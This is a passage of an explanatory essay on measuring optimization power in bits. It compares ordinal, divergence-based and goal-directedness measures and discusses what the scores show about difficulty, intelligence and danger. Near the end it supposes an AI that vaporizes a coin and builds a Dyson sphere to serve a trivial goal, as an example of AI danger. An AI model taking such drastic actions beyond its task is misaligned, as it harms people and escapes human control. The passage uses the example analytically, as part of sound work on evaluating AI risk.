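X4 gets close to 0 bits because it is barely better than the default average of 3.5. X7 gets the full 3 bits because no other outcome can make up for even a small chance of missing it.

If we change only the utility of X7, Garrabrant's score for X6 changes a great deal. This is relevant to the earlier complaint about large and small wins.

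| Utility of X7 | Ordinal score of X6 (bits) | Share score of X6 (bits) | Garrabrant's score of X6 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 2 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 27 | 2 | 0.54 | 0 |

When X6 is almost as good as the best outcome, it scores nearly as much as under the ordinal measure. When X7 is worth 27, the default average equals X6's value of 6, so settling for X6 scores zero. But getting X7 for certain scores 3 bits in every row. Garrabrant's score reflects how much utility an optimizer lost by falling short of the best outcome, not how large the best outcome's advantage was. Standard deviations would better suit someone who wants an enormous win to score more than a narrow one, even when both are the best possible.

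For results worse than the default, *Optimisation Measures* subtracts the least divergence needed to get from the achieved distribution back to something as good as the default. If the process always produces X0, that divergence is infinite, because reweighting a distribution with only one possible outcome can't produce a different one. An alternative in a footnote is to subtract the least divergence from the default needed to do at least as badly. X0 then scores −3 bits and X1 scores −1.01. The first investor scores 0.33 bits and the second scores −0.33.

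### Which way round to measure the divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and *Optimisation Measures* prints the formula with the two distributions the other way round, as D(p‖P). This changes X6's score only slightly, from 1.01 bits to 1.07. But X7 would score infinitely many bits, because the default distribution allows outcomes that X7 rules out.

The printed order also lets impossible outcomes affect the score, which is a strong reason to prefer D(P‖p), the order used above. Suppose we add an outcome with a default probability of zero and a utility of a million. Moving a probability of about 2.5 in a million to it raises the expected utility from 3.5 to 6. Under the printed formula, the divergence for this change is only about 0.000004 bits, so the score of X6 falls to that value. Under D(P‖p), giving any probability to an outcome that was impossible by default makes the divergence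 infinite, so adding the outcome doesn't change the score.

The measure therefore slightly violates condition 1, which the post says it satisfies. If X6 and X7 are equally good, a process that is certain to produce X7 scores 2 bits, because either outcome will do. If X7 is even slightly better, the process scores 3 bits. This jump happens only when a process is certain to achieve the best possible expected utility, so it rarely matters in practice.

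### What we lose without averaging

Suppose a pass-or-fail task has a 50% chance of success by default. The default scores zero bits and guaranteed success scores 1 bit. A process with a 75% chance of success is halfway between them, so it would score 0.5 bits under condition 6, but it scores 0.19 bits under Garrabrant's measure.

A single result therefore has no score of its own, so we can't average scores over repeated runs. If a robot succeeds in 75 runs out of 100, we have to estimate its expected utility first and then calculate the score once. This is slightly inconvenient, but the measure ranks gambles by their expected utility, including the ones Armstrong used to argue against averaging ordinal scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare the lack of a score for single results to having entropy without information, and think its importance depends on how much one wanted the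 analogy with information theory.

They considered sequences of tasks the most interesting direction for future work, because Shannon had required the information from independent events to add up. Garrabrant's score doesn't always do so. Suppose an optimizer gets X6 on one task and X7 on another, and its total utility is the sum of the two. The separate scores are 1.01 and 3 bits, which add up to 4.01. But the joint score is only 3.2 bits, because that is the fewest bits needed to reach a total of 13, by averaging 6.5 on each task. The joint score can never be higher than the sum, since one way to reach the total is to use the fewest bits on each task separately. It equals the sum when the tasks and results are the same, so an optimizer that gets X6 on two such tasks scores 2.01 bits.

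### Later proposals

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter suspected that real systems choose better options with higher probability, rather than always choosing the best one. The scale of the utilities would then be meaningful, because it would show how large a difference has to be before the system responds. Someone replied by asking where the scale would come from.

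*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and illustrates it with a mouse that can go towards or away from a piece of cheese. We predict the mouse's choices with a formula like P*, in which better actions are more likely, and choose the scale that best predicts its actual behaviour. MEG is the improvement over predicting that all actions are equally likely. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit.

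If we used a fixed scale, doubling the value of the cheese would make a mouse that always reaches it look more goal-directed, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Fitting the scale to the behaviour avoids this, and the paper proves that shifting or rescaling the utilities has no effect. For a single choice, MEG equals Garrabrant's score with equally likely actions as the default, as long as the agent does better than random. The two differ when the agent does worse. Under MEG, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's location. The paper notes that we could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

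A more recent definition includes optimization power as an input. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study what happens when a powerful agent optimizes an imperfect version of human values. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a default distribution, a target value function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the new distribution is the same as the default. As k increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and it approaches its maximum as k grows without limit.

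One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the default probability of each outcome by e^(kU) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This produces the same distributions as Garrabrant's measure, with k equal to λ times the natural logarithm of 2. Raising the average utility of our eight outcomes to 6 requires a k of 0.68, and making X7 certain would require an infinite k.

As a score, k has the same fault as Wentworth's bits, since doubling the utilities halves the k needed for the same result. It also can't be compared between different kinds of optimizer. The definition allows an optimizer that always reaches the best outcome for any k above zero, so a power of 0.001 could mean almost nothing or complete success. These problems don't affect the paper's main results, which are about what happens as k becomes infinite. To report how much a Boltzmann optimizer has done,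 though, it is better to convert k into a divergence.

Cross and colleagues also require the probability of a high-value outcome to approach 1 as k grows. This matters for any measure based on expected utility because, if utility had no upper limit, an optimizer could otherwise keep raising its expected utility by putting nearly all the probability on worthless outcomes and a tiny probability on increasingly valuable ones. Garrabrant's score would rise too, but an ordinal measure of the typical result, such as the score of the median outcome, would stay low.

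### Does optimization need a utility function?

Altair now rejects the premise of his 2012 proposal. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says he has never needed to put weights on an ordering while trying to understand optimization. He doesn't think attaching increasing numbers to a ranking adds anything, though it can always be done. He reserves utilities for agents that choose between uncertain results. He studies deterministic systems, in which each starting point leads to a single history, so there are no gambles to compare.

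In reply, one participant suggested that the frequencies of outcomes could perhaps serve as weights, even for something that isn't an agent. For example, a ball rolling down a hill might end up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. The same participant recognized that this is circular, because it defines a system's utilities by what the system usually does and then measures how well the system achieves them.

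*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, argues against relying on orderings alone. When two agents' results are uncertain, an ordering of the states doesn't always determine which agent optimizes more, for the same reason that it can't rank Armstrong's gambles. We could assign each state its ordinal score, taking the default distribution from a reference agent that does nothing, and compare the averages. But we would then be comparing expected rewards, with the bits as the rewards. Since most real environments are uncertain, at least to us, the post concludes that a purely ordinal concept is probably not very useful.

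I think this is a good argument against using an ordering to choose between uncertain processes, but not against using one to describe a result. We can say how unlikely a tidy room would have been without the robot, however much the owner values tidiness.

Dovetail, the research group that Cross and colleagues belong to, now uses both approaches. Its terminology page defines an optimizing system as one that moves up an ordering of states, and uses a probability measure to count the bits. The group's 2026 paper defines an optimizer by its effect on the expected value of a target. The paper uses utilities because it is about how much human value an optimizer might destroy, which a ranking can't express.

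A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two identical agents, one with an easy goal and the other with an impossible one. It isn't clear whether a good measure should give them the same score, because they are equally capable, or favour the one that succeeds. The commenter advised comparing agents only when they have the same utility function. We can then compare their expected utilities directly, without any of these formulas, and the choice of unit and zero point doesn't affect which agent's is higher.

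## Using the bits as evidence of an optimizer

So far we have mostly assumed that an optimizer was present and asked how well it did. Yudkowsky also wants to use the score to judge whether there was an optimizer. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he says that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimized events are strong evidence for processes that produce them.

Bayesian updating multiplies the odds we started with by a likelihood ratio:

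new odds of an optimizer = old odds × P(result | optimizer) / P(result | no optimizer)

To measure the evidence for an optimizer in bits, divide the probability of the result if an optimizer was present by its probability if none was, then take the base-two logarithm. Each bit doubles the odds that an optimizer was present. The ordinal score gives some information about the denominator, though it uses the probability of a result at least as good, not the probability of the result itself. It gives no information about the numerator or the prior odds.

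Suppose we see a 10-bit result in a place where we thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an optimizer. Even if the likelihood ratio were the full 1,024, the odds that an optimizer was present would only rise to about even. Someone who mistook the tail probability for the chance that no optimizer was present would be 99.9% sure that there was one.

### What a p-value can tell us

The tail probability is a one-sided p-value, and the ordinal score is the corresponding S-value. Rafi and Greenland (2020) explain S-values with coin tosses in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*. A 10-bit result is as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance is only 4.3 bits, while particle physicists require about 22 bits to announce a discovery, and geneticists who search the whole genome for associations require about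 27. Both fields set high thresholds because they consider false positives much more likely and much more harmful than missed discoveries.

According to Rafi and Greenland, an S-value measures information against a hypothesis combined with all the assumptions behind the calculation. It doesn't measure support for any hypothesis or the probability of one. For the tidy room, the 11 bits count against the combined claim that nothing optimized the room and that such a room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. A robot may have tidied it, but a neighbour may have done so, or the owner may have underestimated how often the room is tidy anyway. Rafi and Greenland point out that the data could also always have been made up.

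### How likely the result is with an optimizer

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought Yudkowsky was repeating the fallacy behind p-values, and wanted to compare the probability of the actual result with and without optimization. In the commenter's example, any optimizer is known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the tail probability, the chance of doing at least that well without one, is only 1 in 1,024.

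The error comes from using the probability of "at least 10 bits", which leaves out the fact that the result was no better than 10 bits. A 100-bit optimizer always achieves at least 10 bits, so it makes "at least 10 bits" 1,024 times as likely as it would be by chance. But it never achieves exactly 10 bits, so the likelihood ratio for the actual result is zero.

The commenter conceded that the score would work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but thought that Yudkowsky should have stated this assumption. We can't spread probability evenly over every number up to infinity, so we need a maximum. If outcomes vary continuously and an optimizer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to B bits, a score of s provides

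evidence = s − log₂(B ln 2)

With a maximum of 100 bits, we subtract 6.1, so a 10-bit result provides 3.9 bits of evidence, and any score below 6.1 is evidence against an optimizer. With a maximum of 1,000, we subtract 9.4, so the 10-bit result provides only 0.6 bits, but a 500-bit result would provide about 491 bits. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore nearly right for very high scores, as long as we think an optimizer could plausibly achieve them.

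The score also limits how much evidence a result can provide for an optimizer. Suppose the optimizer favours better outcomes, meaning its likelihood ratio never falls as we move up the ordering. If the ratio for our result is r, it is at least r everywhere in the tail, so the optimizer's chance of landing in the tail is at least r times the tail probability p. That chance can't exceed 1, so r can't exceed 1/p. A 10-bit result therefore provides at most 10 bits of evidence for such an optimizer.

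### Inferring the number of tries

To get an actual likelihood, we need a model of what optimizers do. One commenter proposed using best-of-N and asking which number of tries, N, would make the observed result likely. Compared with a single random draw, best-of-N makes a result with tail probability p more likely by a factor of

L(N) = N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

if outcomes vary continuously. This is largest when N is close to 1/p, so the best-fitting N is about two to the power of the score. The factor is then about 1/(ep), where e is 2.718, which makes the evidence 1.44 bits less than the score.

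The middle column of the table gives this factor for a 10-bit result, with p = 1/1,024. The last column is for a pass-or-fail ordering, in which one outcome in 1,024 passes and we know only that the result passed. All the passing outcomes tie, so we compare the chance that at least one of N tries passes with the chance that a single try does.

| Tries (N) | Likelihood ratio, exact rank known | Likelihood ratio, pass or fail |
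|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 377 | 639 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1,024 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴¹⁹ | 1,024 |

When we know the exact rank, the result is strong evidence for an optimizer with a thousand tries and slight evidence against one with ten thousand. It practically rules out an optimizer with a million tries, because the best of a million would almost certainly be far better. Under the pass-or-fail ordering, no outcome is better than a pass, so a pass can never count against a powerful optimizer.

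We rarely know N in advance, so we have to average over the values we consider possible. If N is equally likely to be 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000, the average likelihood ratio for an exact 10-bit result is 80, or 6.3 bits. This raises a 1 in 1,000 chance of an optimizer to about 7%. If there is an optimizer, the chance that N is 1,000 is 79%. But a single result doesn't determine N very precisely, since every value from about 240 to 2,700 fits at least half as well as the best one.

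Statisticians have used the same formula to turn p-values into evidence. Dudbridge (2024), in *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests*, estimates the unknown N (there called β) from the p-value and then corrects for using the same data twice. This gives a rule of thumb that, for small p-values, the odds that there is no effect fall to about 10p times their earlier value. In bits, this subtracts 3.3 from the score, so a 10-bit result provides about 6.7 bits of evidence, close to the 6.3 we got by averaging. Dudbridge considers such figures only a rough measure, because p-values may not follow this formula when there is a real effect.

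Wilson (2019), in *When is a harmonic mean p-value a Bayes factor?*, has reservations about the formula, partly because the ratio hardly changes with p once p is small. For any fixed N, it levels off at N. A 40-bit result is therefore barely better evidence for best-of-10 than a 10-bit result, since each is at most ten times as likely under best-of-10 as under a single draw.

The inferred N is the number of random tries it would take to do about as well, which needn't be the number anyone made. A 40-bit result fits best-of-N with about a trillion tries, but a process that improves on its earlier attempts, as natural selection does, might achieve it with far fewer.

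### Simpler explanations

Even a result that chance can't explain may not need an optimizer to explain it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description of the system that leaves out optimization. That is why he doesn't attribute a goal to a coin that always lands heads.

Suppose a stranger's coin lands heads thirty times in a row. The score is 30 bits if heads are better, but a two-headed coin and a person secretly steering each toss towards heads would both produce this result with certainty. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the thirty heads don't favor either explanation. Suppose that before the tosses we gave the two-headed coin a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the steering 1 in a million. We then replace the coin with a normal one of our own, and it lands heads ten more times.

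| Explanation | At the start | After 30 heads | After 10 more with our coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair tosses | nearly 100% | 0.001% | under 0.0001% |
| Two-headed coin | 0.01% | 99% | 9% |
| Someone steering the tosses | 0.0001% | 1% | 91% |

The last ten heads add less to the score than the first thirty, but they make steering the most likely explanation. If the stranger's coin had caused the first thirty heads, replacing it should have ended the run. Yudkowsky says that optimization is the better explanation when we can disturb a system enough to spoil our predictions of the steps but not our prediction of a narrow final result. In the comments on *Optimization*, he says that an ordinary chain of cause and effect wouldn't reach the same destination if something disturbed it. For instance, to predict where billiard balls will stop after a shot, we normally have to follow every collision.

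Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's definition makes the principle of least action infinitely intelligent. Over short enough stretches, physicists can describe the motion of several planets as following the path that minimizes a quantity called action. The commenter couldn't predict this path, but its action was lower than that of any path they could have suggested, much as a chess champion's moves are both surprising and better than ours. If we rank paths by their action and spread the weights continuously, the planets do score infinitely many bits. But we can predict their motion step by step from the forces on them, without assuming a goal.

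Yudkowsky's condition depends on what the observer can predict. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. Behaviour that gives us good evidence of an optimizer can therefore leave such a mind with nothing further to explain.

### Arguments for design

One reader of the October post joked that it gave believers in intelligent design a new argument, that a universe highly optimized for life implies an optimizing agent. The likelihood ratio shows why Yudkowsky could answer the creationist comparison by pointing to natural selection. Suppose a rabbit scores a million bits against random arrangements of its atoms. Those bits are strong evidence against random assembly, but they don't affect the odds between natural selection and a designer. To compare those two, we need to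 know how likely each was to produce a rabbit, or find features that one makes more likely than the other, such as useless remnants of organs that worked in an ancestor. Yudkowsky also counts natural selection as an optimization process, so evidence for an optimization process needn't be evidence for a mind.

William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, proposed a similar measure called specified complexity. In *The Design Inference* (1998), he argued that we should infer design when an event is extremely improbable under every relevant chance hypothesis and matches a pattern that we can specify independently of the event. He suggested a probability threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits. In a 2005 paper, he started with the negative base-two logarithm of the probability of matching the pattern, then subtracted bits for the number of patterns at least as simple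 and for the number of opportunities the universe has had to produce a match. The first step calculates the ordinal score with the pattern in place of the tail, and the deduction for patterns works much like subtracting bits for the description of a preference ordering.

Dembski's method infers design by eliminating the alternatives. Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober objected in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999) that this accepts design without estimating how probable the observation would be if there were a designer. This is essentially the objection about the 100-bit optimizer. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit, writing in *Synthese* in 2011, criticized the probabilities themselves. They found that Dembski sometimes calculated them from an event's causal history and sometimes treated all arrangements as equally likely. The choice greatly affects the result for an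 organism, because treating all arrangements as equally likely ignores natural selection, the main rival explanation.

We can sometimes estimate how likely a result would be if someone designed it, even if we know very little about the designer. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with flexible cables that carry large currents and remain superconducting at high temperatures. We may not know what the electricity is for, but almost anyone who generates power in one place and uses it in another would benefit from such cables. They are therefore reasonably likely if there were builders, and we know of no natural process that would make them. A random-looking tangle of wire could be just as improbable under random assembly, but we would have no reason to expect builders to want it.

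## Checking what the number leaves out

Even when we are sure that an optimizer produced a result, a large number of bits doesn't necessarily mean that the task was hard or that the optimizer has a mind to admire or fear. People can easily misread the number in these ways, and the word "power" encourages the second misreading. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts found cases where these readings are wrong.

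### Difficulty

In the comments on *Optimization*, Shane Legg objected that the size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to hit if the space is smooth and slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if the space has little structure or slopes away from the target.

Phil Goetz gave an easy case, which is to choose a point as close as possible to zero on every axis. If each coordinate can take 1,024 values, the best point scores 20 bits with two coordinates and 10,000 bits with a thousand. The answer is to set everything to zero in both cases. (Padding the set of outcomes raises scores in the same way.)

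A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post, compared an easy problem with a hard one. The easy problem is to find y such that x + y = z, given x and z. The hard one is to choose which variables in a logical formula are true so that the whole formula is true. If y has 1,000 binary digits, the formula has 1,000 variables, and each problem has a single solution, a random guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of solving either problem, so both solutions score 1,000 bits. But finding y takes a single subtraction, while no known method is fast on every logical formula.

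Another reader hoped to express hard spaces in terms of easy ones before comparing the sizes of their targets. Legg replied that we can always do this by sorting the points from best to worst and taking the first, but sorting them already requires solving the problem.

Yudkowsky's main reply to Legg was that difficulty depends on who is solving the problem. Someone who has lost their keys looks first in the most likely or most convenient places. This search order works rather like a reference measure, and we call a solution "obvious" if it comes early in the order. Writing a chess program like Deep Blue might be as easy for a superhuman programmer as listing the Fibonacci numbers, but the program would play just as well. People also don't find it difficult to keep their hearts beating, although the brain stem and many gene networks constantly work at it.

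Yudkowsky thinks we should compare Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997, and Deep Blue's programmers with natural selection, perhaps counting the economy that built their hardware on the programmers' side. He thinks it is a mistake to compare the programmers' effort with Kasparov's, because Kasparov had to exert himself in every game, while the programmers could win by pressing a button once the program was finished.

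Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* to Toby's puzzle, in which ten million identical bits score higher than a pleasant song of the same length. He said that producing identical bits seemed easy to Toby because a short program for it came to mind at once, and that a mind that couldn't see the pattern but found it very easy to sing MP3 files would disagree.

Suppose no searcher knows the pattern, and each can only submit whole strings to a black box that accepts or rejects them. Hitting a string of identical bits would take about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ random attempts on average, and hitting a song would take far fewer, so the identical bits are now the harder target. But very little help would reverse this. If the box also reported how many bits at the start of the string were identical, a searcher could correct one bit at a time and finish in under ten million attempts.

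The ordinal score measures difficulty for a searcher who guesses blindly, but real searchers usually know more. Legg said only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny his objection. According to these theorems, if we average over every possible way of assigning values to the points in a space, no search method does better than blind guessing. But the problems people solve tend to have slopes and patterns that a good method can exploit.

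Yudkowsky replied by separating the difficulty of a problem from the optimization power exerted in solving it, and both from the intelligence used. This gives up the claim that bits measure difficulty. Legg then pointed out that the post had offered bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", and that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware would get a massive score on a problem like Goetz's. Yudkowsky didn't answer this in the thread. The October post is more careful. It says measuring how impressive a solution is to people requires facts about how people approach problems. In its comments, Yudkowsky says he doesn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

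A commenter called David suggested a partial remedy: scoring optimizers on a whole class of landscapes. Suppose two programs look for the highest of 2²⁰ points on a map. One always walks uphill, and the other can also cross valleys. On a map with a single hill, both reach the top and score 20 bits. On a map with many peaks, the uphill walker might get stuck at a point where one in 64 points is at least as high, which scores 6 bits, while the other program still reaches the top. If half the maps are of each kind, the walker averages 13 bits and the other program averages 20. The average depends on which maps we include, but it distinguishes two programs that score the same on the single-hill map.

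### A formal measure of difficulty

Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, try to measure difficulty itself. They consider every program p that solves a given problem and define

difficulty = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) }

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. As with Kosoy's penalty for computation, exhaustive search adds to the total mainly through its running time, and a specialized program mainly through its length. The difficulty is the lowest total that any program can achieve.

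In one example from Alpcan and colleagues, the task is to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes 3x² + x as large as possible, to within 0.001. The answer is 1. If printing the answer were enough, a program that just printed "1" would solve the problem, and nearly every problem with a short answer would be easy. To prevent this, they require the program to also print a proof that its answer is correct, in a form that a computer can check reasonably quickly. The proof here is short: the curve is level only at x = −1/6, so the highest point must be there or at one of the ends, and comparing the three values shows that it is at x = 1.

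If we divide the range into 2,000 equally likely points, the best one has an ordinal score of 11 bits. On a grid a million times finer, the best point scores 30.9 bits. The proof hardly changes, because it uses the slope of the curve without evaluating most of the points. The researchers call such problems "open-box" because the solver knows the function and can exploit its properties, unlike Yudkowsky's black-box searcher.

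The two quantities are related, though. If listing the candidates takes little computation, exhaustive search takes a number of steps roughly proportional to how many candidates there are, so the difficulty can't be much more than the logarithm of the number of candidates. When a single candidate is best and all have equal weight, this logarithm is also the best candidate's ordinal score. A low score for the best answer therefore limits how difficult the problem can be, but a high score doesn't show that the problem is difficult.

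We can apply the same approach to Toby's strings. If a 200-bit program could, in 2²⁴ steps, print ten million identical bits and a proof that they qualify, the difficulty would be at most 224 bits, compared with a score of 9,999,999 bits. But we can't calculate a difficulty for the song until someone defines "pleasant" precisely enough for a proof.

This definition also can't replace the ordinal score, because it rates a problem and not a result. It doesn't assign a value to the second-best answer, or to how far an optimizer got before it stopped. And since it is based on the best program that could exist, a problem may have a low difficulty even though everyone who has tried it has failed.

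### Effort

Tim Tyler complained on both of Yudkowsky's posts that the measure ignores the number of attempts, the time taken and the resources used. He wrote that if these don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which always finds the best possibility because it checks every one. He also objected that the name "optimisation power" suggests something useful, and asked why it wasn't called a "factor" instead.

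Stuart Armstrong disputed this in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*. The score depends on the outcome an optimizer achieves, so a program that runs out of time gets no credit for what it would have found later. If someone will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an unfinished search, it scores zero.

That is right for a program that prints nothing until it has checked every candidate, but a program that keeps the best candidate so far does much better. Suppose there are 2⁸⁰ equally likely candidates without ties, and a computer checks a billion a second in an order unrelated to their quality. This is best-of-N, so we can calculate the program's expected score at any deadline.

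| Deadline | Candidates checked | Expected score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 × 10¹¹ | 40.0 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 55.6 |
| 10 years | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 59.0 |
| 38 million years | all | 80 |

Tyler largely accepted Armstrong's reply, but said that we still have to state the limits somewhere, because the same search gets a different score in ten years than in ten minutes. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm has no score in the abstract. The score applies to a particular system, including its code, hardware and available power, in a particular setting. Armstrong added that a simple search would score close to zero if competent opponents were trying to stop it.

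Even with the deadline stated, the number doesn't measure how clever the search was. Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a separate quantity, the efficient use of resources. He recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky counts these as resources used, and he compares the suggestion to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said we should regard as "lines spent". By Yudkowsky's standard evolution is stupid, because it used vastly more time and material than human engineers do, even though it produced butterflies and they couldn't.

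*Optimization* suggests dividing the score by the resources used. This works badly for the search in the table, which averages 4 bits a minute over the first ten minutes but only about 0.00001 bits a minute over ten years. By this measure, leaving the program running makes it hundreds of thousands of times less intelligent.

Richard Kennaway considered bits per second in a comment on MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a repost of the October essay for discussion. He pointed out that the rate would be proportional to processor speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent.

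It's safer to give two systems the same time and hardware and compare their scores. If another program reaches 55.6 bits in ten minutes on the same computer, it has matched what exhaustive search does in a year. We should repeat the comparison at several time limits, because the program that leads after ten minutes may not lead after a day.

### Ability and circumstances

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein. The advantage comes from being able to think of actions that wouldn't occur to Einstein, mostly ones that start with logging in to the account, rather than from rank or strength.

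Random outputs don't help here, although they are a fairer baseline for comparing a brilliant peasant with a foolish king. If the password has 12 characters and each can be any of 64 symbols, random typing gets it right once in 2⁷² attempts. Anyone who logs in scores 72 bits, whether they cracked the password or found it on a slip of paper. To measure what the idiot contributed, we have to compare them with people who are also given the password. If half of those people would also have emptied the account, the idiot scores 1 bit.

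An agent's body can affect its score as much as its knowledge does. A reader of *Optimization* found it odd to define intelligence as an ability to shape the world, since amputating a man's limbs would then make him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose optimization power, but if he could still get what he wanted without limbs, he must be very intelligent. In the October thread, another commenter described a brilliant AI with plenty of sensors and electricity but no connection to anything it could affect. It can only think about what it would do, so we can't infer its intelligence from its score.

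A commenter whom Yudkowsky called Will asked where an optimizer ends and its surroundings begin. Will thought he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. He then imagined two identical AIs locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get out. If we count the energy as part of the system, the two AIs are different systems and it isn't surprising that they differ in power, but if we leave it out, identical systems have different powers. Will wanted to know how much of the universe we would have to include to get a unique answer.

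Yudkowsky said this was one reason he wrote about "optimization processes" and not just "optimizers". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew, though much of the effort comes at the end. Describing the whole process this way is sensible, but it doesn't measure how many of the bits are due to the crew. Measuring that requires holding the economy and the science fixed and asking what would have happened with a different crew.

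Robin Hanson asked how Yudkowsky's account distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because you can buy a phone that smart engineers designed instead of designing one yourself. This explains where the phone came from, but it supports Hanson's point, since the buyer doesn't need to be intelligent.

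Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Requiring success in many domains rules out a machine that only plays chess, but not a person with wealth or political power, because both are useful in nearly every domain. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that if we define intelligence as success at one's goals in many different areas, nobody in history was more intelligent than Stalin. Patel accepts that powerful leaders are competent and clever, but doesn't think they are what people mean by superintelligence. Yudkowsky's definition therefore has to rely mainly on the word "efficient" to distinguish intelligence from power, and we would have to count a leader's armies and officials among the resources used.

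### Size of effect

Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads the next time somebody flips it. According to a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI can score at most slightly under 1 bit. This limit would hold even if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of its light, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin had somehow survived.

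The ceiling comes from the preference ordering. No outcome can score more than the best one, so

highest possible score = −log₂ (default probability of the best outcome and its ties)

All the futures in which the coin doesn't land heads tie for best. Together they have a default probability of just over a half, because the coin might also land on its edge or never be flipped. The AI's preference ordering doesn't depend on whether a future contains a Dyson sphere, so building one can't raise the AI's score.

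If the AI reached its goal 99.9% of the time without the sphere and 99.9999% of the time with it, its average score would rise by about 0.001 bits. But an AI with no other goal may still use a star to get that small improvement.

The ceilings for some earlier tasks show how little they have to do with danger.

| Goal | Highest possible score (bits) |
|---|---|
| The coin doesn't land heads | just under 1 |
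| The room is tidy, when it would otherwise be tidy once in 2,048 times | 11 |
| The Rubik's cube is solved | 65.2 |
| The ten million bits are all the same | 9,999,999 |

A toy that solves Rubik's cubes scores over 65 times as much as the AI that builds a Dyson sphere. Each score is correct for its own ordering, but none of the orderings depends on how much damage the system does along the way.

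This matters for Yudkowsky's aim of judging which AIs could greatly help or harm humanity. In *Optimization* he says that an AI with a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers can't do much of either. The AI with the coin doesn't refute this, since it is clearly very capable. But its score doesn't reflect that ability, because its goal doesn't allow a higher score. A low score is therefore evidence that a system is safe only if the task allowed a high one.

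We could measure the harm more directly by ranking futures according to what people want and counting from the bottom. If only one default future in a million is at least as bad for people as the one the AI brings about, the AI scores about 20 bits in the direction of harm, whatever it was trying to do. The score still doesn't measure how bad that future is, which might involve an inconvenience slightly larger than any people have suffered, or the end of civilization.

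A high score can also make an AI seem more dangerous than it is. Armstrong wrote in *How to measure optimisation power* that we needn't fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One commenter considered this a feature of the measure, because it shows that little improvement is possible in that direction. Another described a task where every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. The first bit gets an optimizer to 0.99, and the next hundred can add at most 0.01. The commenter blamed the task for this, not the AI. That seems fair, but someone who knows only that the AI scored 101 bits can't tell whether it has done anything important.

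To compare how dangerous systems are, we need to know what each could do with other goals and in other settings. A commenter on the same post recalled a suggestion to define optimization power as the capacity to achieve narrow goals across a standard set of environments. The AI with the coin would do very well on that test if it could apply the same skills to other goals. Another commenter suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. This would give a useful ranking only if a much higher-ranked optimizer nearly always won, and it wouldn't apply to a system with no rivals.

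### A checklist for claims

Before using a score to support a claim, we should check what else the claim depends on. The entries below assume we have already stated the outcomes, ordering and reference measure, and allowed for luck.

| Claim | Can the score support it? |
|---|---|
| Chance would rarely produce a result this good | Yes, if the reference measure describes chance correctly |
| One system got a better result than another | Yes, if both faced the same task and we used the same ordering and measure |
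| The problem was difficult | No. We also need to know its structure and what the solver knew |
| The system is intelligent | No. We also need to know its time, hardware, information and help |
| It would do as well at something else | No. We need to test it on other tasks |
| The result is valuable | No. We need to know how much better it is than the alternatives |
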